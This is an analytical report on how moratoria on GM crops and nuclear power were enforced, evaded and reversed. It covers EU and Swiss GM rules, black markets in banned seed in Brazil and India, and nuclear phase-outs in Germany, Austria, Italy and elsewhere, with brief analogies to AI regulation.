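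EU farmers could also still legally buy the genetically modified products they most needed. Products approved before October 1998 stayed on the market throughout, and imports of new ones resumed in 2004, so livestock farmers had little reason to smuggle or to press for repeal.

Accidental contamination caused more trouble than smuggling. The EU did not allow even a trace of a GM variety it had not approved, and from 2007 this rule blocked American shipments of corn gluten, a maize by-product used as feed. European feed traders warned that neither Argentina nor Brazil could guarantee cargoes free of unapproved varieties.

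Gene editing makes this kind of enforcement harder, because a laboratory test at the port cannot, so far, distinguish many edited plants from conventionally bred ones. The consumer group SAFE opposes the 2026 regulation for this reason. Its deputy director complained in AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) of "invisible and undetectable" plants with no labelling or traceability requirements. But the difficulty of testing is also an argument against a strict rule. The United States, Canada and China do not treat such plants as genetically modified, so an EU that did would have to rely on exporters for records that their governments may not require.

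### What the halt cost and what it bought

Critics most often cite the loss to American maize growers, which industry estimates put at $300 million a year. That figure overstates the damage because it is roughly the whole value of the trade before the halt, and growers could sell at least some of the grain elsewhere. Keeping GM and conventional crops apart is also expensive, because firms need separate storage and shipping or must clean their equipment thoroughly between loads. Some of the harm fell on Europe, where the feed trade around 2010 partly blamed feed shortages on the EU's strict limits on accidental traces of GM crops.

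Supporters claimed three main benefits: protection from harm, consumer choice, and public trust. The protection from harm looks small, because several scientific reviews cited by Herzog and Parson concluded that GM crops pose health and environmental risks similar to those of conventional crops. Such reviews cannot rule out every long-term ecological effect, but they give little reason to think that the halt prevented serious harm.

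Consumers benefited unevenly. Those who wanted to avoid GM ingredients could do so, but those who would have bought them found almost none on sale. Many American manufacturers chose not to sell GM products in the EU under the labelling rules. Shoppers who object to GM farming in principle still cannot tell which meat came from animals fed on GM soya.

The best argument for the halt is that it protected public trust, but this is also the hardest benefit to measure. British authorities had at first insisted that "mad cow disease" could not pass to people who ate beef, but by 1996 there was evidence that it could. Dioxin turned up in Belgian meat and eggs in 1999. EU officials argued that they needed to be cautious with GM food to win back consumers, and a regulator who kept approving crops against public opposition after those episodes might have lost its remaining authority. On this evidence,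 the halt did more to ease political conflict than to improve safety, and foreign exporters bore much of the cost.

### Switzerland's moving end date

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, openly adopted a moratorium on growing GM crops, whereas the EU never formally declared its own halt. Swiss voters approved the moratorium in November 2005 for five years, to end on November 27, 2010. It is still in force more than twenty years later. Parliament has extended it five times, most recently in June 2025, and it will run until the end of 2030, according to the Swiss biosafety committee (SECB)'s page *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

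The reason for the delay kept changing. The government proposed the first extension, to November 2013, so that a national research programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants could finish, as the Swiss government's *GMO-free agriculture* explains. The researchers found no environmental risks specific to GM farming. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, as a later Swiss government report acknowledges. The government then wanted until 2021 to work out how GM and GM-free farms could coexist, according to the environment office's *Legal bases and requirements*. The fourth extension, to the end of 2025, came with an instruction to draft rules for new breeding techniques. The fifth was meant to avoid a legal vacuum because those rules were not ready in time.

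By 2025, extending the moratorium had broad support in the Swiss parliament. The lower house voted 153 to 42 in favour, Swissinfo reported, and the upper house approved the extension with no votes against. The original bill would have added only two years, but the government asked for five.

Each extension was easy to secure. The moratorium places little burden on researchers and livestock farmers because it allows field trials and imports of GM food and feed, and unfinished legislation was always a respectable reason to wait. Parliament also changed the original ban on marketing into an order to officials not to grant permits, which makes the moratorium about as simple to enforce as the EU's halt.

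Gene editing may finally strain the Swiss moratorium. Edited plants currently fall under it, and the government's draft law would require a risk assessment for all of them, with no equivalent of the EU's Category 1. The industry association scienceindustries (2026), which has a commercial interest in the matter, warns that Switzerland could fall behind with what it calls the most restrictive rules in Europe. A policy brief from the University of St. Gallen's *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* also argues for rethinking the moratorium, saying that the evidence increasingly shows no higher risk from GM plants than from conventional ones.

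### Did the halt wear both sides down?

Herzog and Parson judged that the EU's halt resolved no question of risk but may have reduced the conflict by "exhausting both sides" until they would give up absolute positions. The first claim holds up well. They offer three explanations for it: many opponents had motives other than risk, opponents distrusted the experts who assessed it, and the EU never acknowledged the halt as a pause for study. Switzerland provides a test of the third explanation. Its moratorium was official and came with a research programme designed to inform the decision, but parliament kept the moratorium in place after the results proved reassuring. Declaring a pause and funding research evidently did not settle the matter, which suggests that the opponents' other motives mattered more.

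The evidence for exhaustion is weaker. Exhaustion fits the trade dispute, where two complainants settled for regular meetings and the third stopped pressing its case. It fits the growing of crops less well. The 2015 directive came eleven years after approvals resumed, so the halt can have contributed only a little to it, and the directive did more to let governments set different policies than to bring them to agreement. A country that wanted to prohibit GM crops could continue to do so on a sounder legal basis.

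By 2026 some opponents of genetically modified crops had changed their position, but only on gene editing. In APA-OTS's *Bernhuber pocht auf praxistaugliche Umsetzung bei neuen Züchtungsmethoden* (2026), Alexander Bernhuber, an Austrian conservative in the European Parliament, welcomed the regulation on gene editing because the new methods could produce hardier plants that need less fertiliser. He also stressed that older kinds of genetic modification would remain prohibited in Austria.

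## How did black markets in banned seed form in Brazil and India?

Many farmers in Brazil and India wanted GM crops, so when courts and regulators withheld approval, they smuggled seed, saved it from their own harvests or bought it from unlicensed breeders. Officials seized only a tiny fraction of this seed, and both countries later legalised a GM crop that farmers were already growing. Europe's halt on GM crops, by contrast, needed little policing because few Europeans wanted them.

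Farmers broke the law to plant the seed because it offered herbicide tolerance or insect resistance. Herbicide tolerance lets a farmer spray a whole field with glyphosate, a weedkiller that kills most plants, without harming the crop. Insect-resistant Bt crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produce a protein toxic to bollworms, the caterpillars that ruin cotton.

### Brazil's court order

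In June 1998 Monsanto, the American maker of the herbicide Roundup (glyphosate), asked Brazil to approve its glyphosate-tolerant soya. On September 16, in a case brought by the consumer group IDEC, a federal judge barred the government from registering the crop for commercial planting until its environmental impact had been evaluated (Borges, 2004, *GMO Timeline in Brazil*). The restriction ended in November, but in June 1999 a judge banned planting and sale until the government had written safety and labelling rules. Monsanto appealed and lost.

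*The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil* (Bauer 2006) treats these orders as a single judicial moratorium from 1998 to 2003. The moratorium was very hard to end by meeting its terms, because developers needed an environmental assessment to run field trials and needed field trials to complete the assessment. Brazil had 350 approved trials in 1999, and the number collapsed the following year.

Illegal GM seed was in Brazil before the moratorium began. In February 1998 federal police confiscated sacks of it in Rio Grande do Sul, the southernmost state. The seed came from Argentina, where farmers had taken up GM soya soon after 1995. The state shares a 500-kilometre border with Argentina and has a long history of smuggling. So the moratorium did not create the black market, but it blocked the legal supply that might have replaced it.

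Farmers wanted the GM soya mainly because it made weeds cheaper to control. In *Seed Activism* (Peschard, 2022), Luiz Fernando Benincá, a large grower in southern Brazil, says he had been spending a fortune on two or three herbicides at once. The GM crop did not necessarily yield more, and farmers who compared it with conventional soya during a drought in early 2004 reported that it yielded 6 percent less.

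Soya also breeds true, so a farmer can sow part of one harvest as the next year's seed. The average yield in Rio Grande do Sul in 1999 was about 1.46 tonnes per hectare, according to IBGE's official crop statistics, *Produção Agrícola Municipal*. Sowing a hectare takes very roughly 60 kilograms of seed, or one standard sack, so each sack sown produced about 24. If farmers kept everything for seed, one smuggled sack could become about 14,000 in three harvests.

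### The 1999 enforcement drive

The left-wing Workers' Party won the Rio Grande do Sul state election in October 1998, and the new governor declared the state a GM-free zone. The outgoing agriculture secretary pointed out that an estimated 15 percent of the state's soya was already GM. In February 1999 the governor proposed a ban but could not get a majority for it in the state parliament, so he amended an existing decree to require notification and an environmental assessment for any GM planting. Officials then closed 50 experiments that had no assessment.

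Later that year the state took action against commercial growers. Inspectors ran 700 tests on grain silos, confiscated 3,588 sacks of GM soya and referred 24 producers to the federal police, one for every 127,000 hectares of soya in the state. Farmers' organisations responded with roadblocks and civil disobedience, and refused to cooperate with officials.

On November 11 the vice-governor, Miguel Rossetto, brought the parties together and reached a compromise with some of them. Enforcement would stop for three weeks while farmers replaced GM seed with conventional seed, and the state bank would cover the cost. Soya processors supported the plan, but FARSUL, the main federation of large farmers, walked out. On December 8, by Bauer's account, the state parliament blocked all enforcement on the grounds that GM crops were a federal matter, though a chronology in the same chapter dates this to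 April 2000. A court restored the state's powers in November 2000. By then farmers had harvested another crop and could save seed from it.

The state government had misjudged what its voters would support. In a survey of 418 people in and around the state capital that December, 72 percent said they would not buy GM products, but only 35 percent thought farmers who planted GM crops should be prosecuted.

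### What the seizures amounted to

The inspectors seized 3,588 sacks of 60 kilograms each, or about 215 tonnes. The state harvested 4,467,110 tonnes of soya in 1999. *Os cinqüenta municípios brasileiros maiores produtores de milho e soja* (Tsunechiro and Freitas, 2001) gives the same figure. The inspectors therefore seized about one tonne in every 20,750 harvested.

Most of that harvest was conventional, so the share of illegal soya that inspectors caught is a more useful figure, but it depends on a disputed estimate of how much soya was GM. In September 1999 the main seed producer said that 30 percent of the state's soya was GM. The state's agriculture secretary, José Hermeto Hoffmann, accused the industry of inventing facts and asked the federal police to investigate. His own test kits found 4 percent in November. Both sides had a reason to skew their estimates, because a higher GM share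 made the GM-free policy look less achievable. Inspectors caught about one tonne of illegal soya in 830 if Hoffmann's figure was right, and about one in 6,200 if the seed producer's was.

These fractions may understate the effect of the drive, because farmers in southern Brazil sow soya between October and December and some of the sacks probably held seed. If all of them did, they would have been enough to plant about 3,600 hectares, which is 0.12 percent of the state's soya area, or 3 percent of the illegal area on Hoffmann's estimate. But farmers could have replaced all the seized sacks in two harvests by starting with seven sacks of seed.

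Nobody kept official statistics on the illegal crop. Estimates that Bauer collected put GM soya at 15 percent of the state's soya in 1999, 30 percent in 2000 and 80 percent by 2004. The early figures are shaky, but there is little doubt that GM soya became most of the state's crop while it was illegal.

### Legalisation one season at a time

In early 2003, farmers in Rio Grande do Sul were about to harvest a large crop that they could not legally sell. On March 26, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's new federal government issued a decree allowing the crop to be sold within Brazil for that year only. An appeal judge lifted the ban on planting in August, but two of the judge's colleagues restored it in September.

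A second decree, issued on September 25, let growers plant GM soya until the end of the year, but only with seed saved from their own 2003 crop. They could not sell the seed or take it to another state, and they had to sign a contract accepting various obligations. The decree thus favoured people who had already broken the law, because farmers who had obeyed the moratorium had no GM seed to save and no legal way to buy any.

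In December the decree became law, without its provision making growers solely responsible for damage to the environment or third parties. A third decree extended the arrangement, and in 2005 a biosafety law legalised the soya permanently. That law also covered stem-cell research, and supporters brought patients in wheelchairs into parliament before the March vote, which they won by 352 to 60. Bauer found that the press coverage made little reference to the GM dispute.

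Monsanto collected royalties on illegal soya more successfully than the state had confiscated it. In September 2003 it announced that anyone who planted its soya would have to pay royalties when they sold the harvest. Seed companies normally include royalties in the price of seed, but these farmers had not bought their seed from Monsanto. The system was working by 2006, according to Peschard. The point of sale was a good place to check because farmers can hide what they are growing more easily than they can avoid selling it. A royalty is also easier to enforce than a ban because farmers who pay it keep their crop.

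### Why farmers further north held back

Under the same moratorium, farmers in Paraná and Mato Grosso, the two Brazilian states with the largest soya harvests, mostly kept to conventional varieties. This is Bauer's best evidence that illegal seed does not always displace legal seed. European retailers were avoiding GM ingredients during the EU's halt, and buyers paid 4 to 10 percent extra for conventional soya in Europe and as much as 40 percent extra in Japan. The head of Paraná's agricultural federation said that 70 percent of the state's soya went to those two markets.

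State governments there also enforced the rules, but with the support of many of their farmers. Paraná destroyed smuggled seed and in October 2003 banned GM soya throughout the state, including its ports. Mato Grosso do Sul ran a "clean soya" campaign to persuade growers to keep using conventional seed. Brazil's soya production rose from 23 million tonnes in 1996 to 51 million in 2004, and Bauer attributes the expansion in these regions entirely to conventional crops. Rio Grande do Sul, officially GM-free, lost its European customers to these regions.

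Bauer probably draws too sharp a contrast between north and south. Embrapa, the federal agricultural research corporation, reported that parliamentary hearings had found that thousands of farmers in several states, with holdings of every size, had GM soya. Soya flowers according to day length, so seed bred for Argentina suits southern Brazil much better than Mato Grosso, which is far closer to the equator. Northern farmers may have turned down smuggled seed partly because it would have grown badly.

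The spread of GM crops after legalisation also suggests that the premium for conventional soya was only part of the explanation. By 2019 Brazil had 53 million hectares of GM crops, more than any country except the United States. The premium helped to keep farmers within the law for several years, when the alternative was illegal and often unsuitable seed, but it did not keep Brazilian agriculture GM-free once companies could sell approved varieties.

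### Bt cotton in Gujarat

India's black market began before the country had approved any GM crop. In 2001 Bt cotton turned up on thousands of hectares in the western state of Gujarat while field trials were still under way, according to GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops. The trade magazine BioSpectrum reports that an Indian company, Navbharat, had sold the seed for at least three seasons without a biosafety review.

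The central government declared the cotton illegal. In March 2002 it approved three other Bt varieties, from a joint venture between Monsanto and the Indian company Mahyco, for three years in six states. GMWatch calls this "approval-by-contamination" and blames the biotechnology industry for spreading the seed. The timing supports the claim that illegal planting led to the approval, though the trials were already far along and India might have approved Bt cotton anyway. The blame for spreading the seed fits Navbharat better than Monsanto, whose approved seed then had to compete with the illegal seed. Ronald Herring, a political scientist at Cornell University, points out in an essay for CASI, a centre for research on India, that the illegal cotton was spreading before Monsanto had sold any seed there.

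The illegal trade continued after approval because the approval did not cover Navbharat's seed. The case against the company dragged on and its cotton stayed popular. Small producers in rural Gujarat also began breeding their own Bt hybrids after the government declared the original seed illegal. This takes more work than saving soya, because hybrid cotton does not breed true and someone must cross two parent plants for each new batch. But Gujarat had produced the world's first hybrid cotton, and many people there knew how to do it. One farmer told Herring in 2005 that it was not hard.

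Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha studied the Gujarat case in *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India* and concluded that the government could have enforced the law. They found no obvious threat to biosafety, and they attribute the lack of enforcement to the popularity of the illegal seed, the effective monopoly on legal seed and India's federal system. A national regulator decided which seed was lawful, but policing the sellers fell largely to state governments, which were answerable to the farmers. Brazil had the same division of powers, and the parliament of Rio Grande do Sul used it to stop the inspections.

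### The moratorium on Bt brinjal

India declared an explicit moratorium on its next GM crop, Bt brinjal (aubergine). The national regulator cleared it in October 2009, but in February 2010 the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, suspended its release until independent studies satisfied both scientists and the public that it was safe. The moratorium had no end date, and nobody was responsible for deciding when the public was satisfied. It was still in force in 2019, when Bt brinjal was found in a field in the northern state of Haryana and the authorities destroyed the crop. Neighbouring Bangladesh had approved Bt brinjal in 2013, so seed was available nearby, but there are few known cases of illegal planting compared with those involving cotton.

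Safety studies would not have resolved every objection. The developers had used local varieties, including one that farmers in the village of Mattu had grown for four centuries. In 2010 an Indian organisation showed that the developers had not obtained the permission that India's biodiversity law requires. The resulting lawsuit reached the Supreme Court. In 2021 Peschard thought that it might stay unresolved indefinitely for political reasons.

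### Herbicide-tolerant cotton

The largest illegal trade is in cotton that combines the Bt trait with tolerance to glyphosate. Monsanto applied for approval but withdrew its application in 2016 over a royalty dispute with the government. Farmers who wanted the seed then had no legal supplier, and no decision on approval was pending.

By June 2018 many Indian farmers were openly sowing unapproved herbicide-tolerant cotton. The government did little because it feared angering farmers before the 2019 election, according to a Reuters report republished in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why isn't India's government arresting farmers using unapproved herbicide-tolerant GMO cotton seeds?* (2018). Some farmers later used the crop as a protest, and Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Let the government arrest us’* (2021) describes plans to plant more of it in defiance of the restrictions.

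In July 2019 the agriculture minister told the Lok Sabha (2019), the lower house of India's parliament, that Maharashtra, a major cotton state, had confiscated 9,387 packets and 1,087 kilograms of loose illegal seed and opened 20 police cases. The seed industry put illegal sales the following year at 3 million packets. The packets seized equal about 0.3 percent of that number, though this is a rough comparison because it sets one state's seizures against sales in a later year.

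Estimates of the trade's size need care:

- **Packets sold.** An official of the National Seed Association of India said in 2021 that illegal sales had reached at least 7.5 million packets, against 3 million a year earlier. SciDev.Net carried the figures in *India fails to weed out illegal herbicide tolerant cotton*. The association represents seed producers, who lose sales to the illegal trade and want the government to act against it.
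- **Share of the market.** An Indian Express report put it at nearly a fifth of GM cotton seed, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *With India dragging its feet on approving insect resistant Bt GMO corn* (2022). This would agree with 7.5 million packets if farmers bought about 40 million in all, but both figures may come from the industry. The report also dates the seed's first appearance to 2019, at least a year too late.
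- **Share of land.** The 2021 article on the protests says that farmers planted illegal cotton on 25 to 35 percent of Maharashtra's cotton area, without explaining who measured it.

More recent evidence is anecdotal but more direct. Down To Earth's *Silent spread* (2025) describes a visit to a seed shop where an assistant brought out packets from Gujarat and said they were in high demand. The seed was supposed to resist both bollworm and glyphosate, but the packets were not labelled as GM. The owner admitted that selling the seed was "technically illegal" and said it was only for his own fields.

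The trade was still going on in 2026. On July 2 inspectors found a trader in the town of Kagaznagar, in the southern state of Telangana, selling herbicide-tolerant cotton seed from a well-known manufacturer. Ten days later Telangana Today's *Police, Agriculture officials draw flak for being silent in HT cotton seeds* (2026) reported criticism of the police and agriculture officials for saying nothing about the case. If the allegation about the manufacturer is true, the black market now includes established companies as well as smugglers and village breeders.

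### Stealth seeds

Herring calls such seed "stealth seeds". His *Stealth seeds* (2007) compares Indian cotton with Brazilian soya and argues that farmers and small traders save, cross, repackage and exchange the seed in a market that neither companies nor states can control. His *Opposition to transgenic technologies* (2008) adds that farmers turn to illicit seed when legal seed is too expensive or too heavily regulated.

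Banned seed is hard to control in both countries because it reproduces, so a confiscated sack is easy to replace. The weights of an AI model can likewise be copied. Illegal soya also looks like any other soya, so inspectors in Rio Grande do Sul had to test silos to find it. Indian farmers may legally sell one another unbranded seed. This right excludes unapproved GM varieties, but unmarked bags are common enough that they don't make a sale look suspicious.

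Farmers also have more to gain than to lose by planting banned seed. They benefit from cheaper weeding or fewer bollworms within a season, whereas any harm to the environment may appear years later and fall on other people. Punishment is rare because farmers are numerous and vote, and many other voters sympathise with them. Herring thinks illegal seed reaches poor farmers more readily than seed sold under patents and licences, so a crackdown can look like an attack on the poor.

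But Herring goes too far in suggesting that states cannot control the seed at all. Ramaswami and colleagues found that India could have enforced its rules, and Monsanto collected royalties on illegal soya, which shows that it could be traced once it reached a buyer. Farmers' demand for the crop matters at least as much as how easily it multiplies. Menasche, in *Legalidade, legitimidade e lavouras transgênicas clandestinas*, contrasts the protests in Rio Grande do Sul with France, where the government ordered illegal GM rapeseed destroyed and apparently met no resistance. The French farmers had planted it by accident, so they had less reason to fight for it.

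### Harm to buyers, and the case for legal supply

Farmers who buy illegal seed cannot tell from the packet what they are getting. Bizz Buzz's *Industry urges farmers to avoid illegal cotton seeds* (2026) reports that growers in some areas saw yields fall from 10–15 quintals to 4–6 (a quintal is 100 kilograms). These figures appear alongside warnings from seed companies that want those customers back, and they do not separate the effects of bad seed from those of bad weather. Fraud is still a real problem, and a government reply to the Lok Sabha records that Karnataka seized 1,100 packets of fake Bt cotton seed and arrested suppliers. Farmers cheated this way can hardly complain without admitting to an illegal purchase.

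Supporters of approval reply that the ban itself causes much of this harm. A licensed company would have to label its seed and could lose its reputation or its licence if the seed failed. India's plant variety law also entitles farmers to compensation when registered seed does not perform as advertised. According to Peschard, farmers have not been able to use this provision after crop failures, so legal buyers are better protected than illegal ones, but by less than the law implies. *The Seeds Bill, 2025*, a draft from the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare, would regulate the quality of seed on sale, but it won't help people who buy seed illegally.

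Five years after India legalised Bt cotton, Herring counted dozens of competing hybrids and found that prices had dropped significantly, which gave farmers less reason to buy illegal seed. But farmers were still making their own hybrids for the grey market. Legal supply probably shrinks an illegal trade most when it is also cheap.

Legalising the seed would do less about resistant weeds. J.S. Mishra, who directs India's government institute for weed research, warns that indiscriminate spraying of glyphosate can produce weeds that survive it. This can happen with licensed seed too. In Brazil, where the soya has been legal since 2005, Benincá told Peschard that glyphosate "no longer does the job" and that growers now also use a range of other pesticides.

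## How have governments stopped nuclear power, and why were many bans reversed?

Governments have stopped nuclear power by referendum, by agreeing closures with the owners of reactors, and by making approval of new plants depend on a condition that nobody has yet met. Operators complied almost completely, because a company cannot run a power station in secret. The greater harm came from the coal and gas that replaced the reactors. Fuel prices, climate targets and rising demand for electricity have since led Sweden, Belgium, Italy, Taiwan and several US states to loosen or lift their restrictions, though few new reactors have followed. In the United States, construction stalled for decades without a national ban.

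### A referendum, a negotiation and a condition

Austria built a nuclear power station and never switched it on. Parliament had voted unanimously for the plant, and construction began at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in April 1972. In 1976 a government campaign to explain the benefits of nuclear power started a public argument, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. The government then put the start-up to a referendum. On November 5, 1978, voters rejected it by about 30,000 votes (1,606,777 to 1,576,709).

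The plant had cost the equivalent of about €1.4 billion today. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave opposition supporters a reason to vote no even if they liked nuclear power. The result may therefore reflect opinions of Kreisky as much as opinions of nuclear power. Parliament nevertheless banned nuclear power that December. Some politicians' efforts to reverse the ban faded after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, and the ban has been part of the constitution since 1999. The utilities built a coal-burning power station nearby.

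Germany negotiated the closure of its existing reactors with their owners. Nuclear power supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity, but protesters had opposed it since the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl had reached much of the country. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, made a deal with the utilities in 2000 and put it into law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. A reactor that had used up its quota had to close, though owners could transfer quota from older reactors to newer ones. The last reactor was expected to close in about 2022. The companies had agreed to these terms and could expect to recover their investment, so they had few grounds to sue.

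In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government reopened the bargain and extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami struck Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) reports that an estimated 250,000 Germans joined protests in the following days and weeks. The government almost immediately suspended the extensions and took eight older reactors offline for three months of tests. That summer, before any of the eight had restarted, parliament cancelled the extensions, closed those reactors permanently and gave the other nine fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

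The three-month moratorium was legally the weakest step. In 2013 a court in the state of Hesse ruled that the order to shut the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials had not given its owner, RWE, a hearing. By then parliament had made the closure permanent, so RWE could claim damages but could not restart the plant. An emergency halt can evidently last long enough for legislators to replace it, even if a court later finds it illegal.

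Germany's last three reactors ran a few months past their deadline because Russia had cut its gas deliveries, and closed on April 15, 2023.

A 1976 California law barred the state's energy commission from approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven technology for permanently disposing of highly radioactive waste. It did not close any existing plant. Utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the US Supreme Court agreed on that point but upheld the law because California said its purpose was economic. The state's concern was that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut early, leaving customers to cover the cost. The justices declined to ask whether this was the legislators' real motive.

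By the same reasoning, if Congress overrode state laws on AI safety, a state might still be able to restrict data centres on grounds of electricity prices and water use, as New York did in its own moratorium.

Fifty years later, the United States still has no permanent disposal site for spent nuclear fuel. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, but Nevada fought the decision, and federal funding stopped around 2010. The condition for lifting California's moratorium is therefore one that California cannot meet on its own and that Nevada has strong reasons to block. California legislators have been more flexible about existing reactors. In 2022 they voted to keep Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant, open for five years beyond its planned closure in 2025.

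### Why nobody ran a reactor illegally

Germany had seventeen power reactors in 2011, and officials knew where they all were. Each needed an operating licence, a large trained staff and regular deliveries of specialised fuel that few companies make and international inspectors count. The owners were large utilities with other power stations and millions of customers. Defying the government over one reactor would have put the rest of their business at risk, and the owners that objected to the closures went to court.

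A power reactor also earns money only by sending electricity into the grid. Four companies run Germany's high-voltage network, and European grid operators publish hourly output for power stations larger than 100 megawatts, so a reactor that kept running after its closing date would have shown up in the figures. Jarvis and his co-authors used these figures to study the phase-out.

Nuclear power bans are easy to enforce partly because owners run reactors to sell electricity, and those sales are public. A government that does not need to sell electricity can hide a reactor for a while. Syria built one in the desert with no visible connection to the grid, and Israel bombed it in 2007.

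Customers had no reason to look for an illegal supplier either, since electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from any other source. They could also still use nuclear power legally by importing it. Italy closed its own reactors and became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from nuclear plants in neighbouring countries, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). European farmers similarly fed their animals imported GM soya that they could not grow themselves.

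Like a reactor, a large AI data centre is big and needs a grid connection. But its power use does not show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one, whereas an operating reactor can only be doing one thing.

### What the German phase-out cost

Germany spent almost nothing on policing the closures, but it paid the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation, mostly because the government had reversed its policy twice. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out and ruled that parliament could cancel the extra years granted in 2010 without compensation. But it found that the companies were entitled to compensation for quota from the original deal that the new fixed dates left them unable to use, and for money they had invested because they trusted the extension. Vattenfall, a utility owned by the Swedish state, had also taken Germany to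 international arbitration. A settlement in 2021 ended all these cases.

Replacing the electricity cost much more, although the amount is disputed. Between 2010 and 2017, Germany's renewable capacity rose from 52 to 112 gigawatts, output from coal plants stayed roughly level, and net electricity exports grew from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours. These totals suggest that renewable energy replaced the lost nuclear power, but they do not show how much coal Germany would have burned if it had built the wind and solar plants and also kept its reactors.

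To estimate that, Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much each power station would produce, given electricity demand, fuel prices, the weather and other conditions. They then ran the model for Germany with and without the phase-out. The difference gave them the extra output from each fossil-fuel plant, from which they estimated the extra pollution, the resulting deaths and the monetary cost.

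*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* found that coal plants and net imports made up most of the lost nuclear output. Germany's electricity exports still rose, but they would have risen more if the reactors had stayed open. Its published version puts the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Even the low estimate for a single year exceeds the total compensation the utilities received. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) reports that the effects persisted through 2019, the last year of data.

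These figures are lower than those first reported in the news. The 2020 working paper, which used data up to 2017, estimated $12 billion a year, or about €10.6 billion at 2017 exchange rates. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* reported the working paper's estimate of 1,100 deaths a year, which may be higher than the published version's.

Supporters of the phase-out object to the comparison. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019), which appeared before the study, dismisses the claim that Germany could have closed coal plants first as "revisionist history". The political will to build so much wind and solar power came partly from the wish to replace nuclear power, so Germany might have built less of both if it had kept its reactors. Deschenes reports that coal and imports still filled most of the gap after accounting for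 faster investment in renewables. That answers part of the objection, but data from power stations cannot show what parliament would have subsidised if the reactors had stayed open.

Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that the study addressed a fairly obvious question. He said everyone already knew that coal probably did more harm than nuclear power, and that the more important issue was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. Jarvis replied that debate about the phase-out had focused on prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution secondary at best. Both points are reasonable. The study is about the order in which Germany closed its power stations, and it does not show that a country without coal plants should keep its reactors.

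*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a separate analysis of hourly generation data, also finds that the closures increased avoidable carbon emissions. WePlanet (2026), a campaign group that supports nuclear power, claims that the phase-out caused 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. It assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost output until 2023, so it attributes at most 2 percent to imports and to renewables that Germany built because of the phase-out.

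The benefits are harder to measure because they are mainly accidents that did not happen. The published study concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. Yet in a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported it. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, especially if they remember Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. There is good evidence that closing reactors before coal plants caused deaths, but much weaker evidence of how many.

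### Which bans survived

Most of the countries that restricted nuclear power have since changed course, but only some of them have finished doing so.

| Place | Restriction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Ban since 1978 | In force |
| Germany | Phase-out, completed in 2023 | In force, with no reactors left running |
| Australia | Federal ban since the late 1990s | In force |
| Switzerland | Ban on new plants, approved in 2017 | In force, with a vote on lifting it due in February 2027 |
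| Sweden | Decision in 1980 to close all reactors by 2010 | Abandoned; new reactors are legal |
| Belgium | Law of 2003 to close reactors after 40 years | Repealed in 2025 |
| Italy | Programme ended after a 1987 referendum | Parliament has voted for a return; no reactor authorised |
| Taiwan | Phase-out, completed in May 2025 | Being reversed; restart possible from 2028 |

Sweden reversed its nuclear phase-out in stages between 2010 and 2024. After a referendum in 1980, its parliament had resolved to close all the country's reactors by 2010. By that year only two of the twelve had closed, because nobody had found an acceptable replacement for the rest. In June 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let owners replace old reactors at the same sites. Owners still shut four more reactors before 2024 because they were losing money. Since January 2024 the law has set no limit on the number or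 location of reactors.

Belgium began to reverse its nuclear phase-out in response to a fuel shock. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a government that included two Green parties agreed to keep two of the country's seven reactors open for another ten years. Their operator, Engie, had been preparing to close them, and the state had to take a half share in them to get Engie's cooperation. Parliament repealed the whole phase-out law in May 2025, by 102 votes to 8. The other five reactors closed between 2022 and 2025.

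In Italy's 1987 referendum, voters abolished three measures that supported nuclear power, including one that let a committee of ministers choose plant sites when regional governments failed to do so. The ballot did not include a question on whether to keep nuclear power, but the government then ended the programme. Voters rejected a revival in 2011, a few months after Fukushima. In 2026 parliament voted to return to nuclear power, by 155 to 86 in the lower house in June and by 81 to 51 in the Senate on September 23. The law gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), but it does not authorise any plant.

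Giorgia Meloni's government justifies the change by the war in Ukraine, climate targets and growing demand for electricity, including from data centres. Public opinion has also shifted. In a survey in June 2026, about 55 percent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant, and support was strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. Cost may be a greater obstacle. The government favours small modular reactors, which companies would make largely in factories. ABC News cites industry estimates of €3 billion to €6 billion for a 300-megawatt reactor. Per megawatt, that is five to ten times what Austria paid for Zwentendorf, after adjusting for inflation. Michele Governatori of ECCO, an Italian climate think tank, expects the new rules to show how few private investors are interested.

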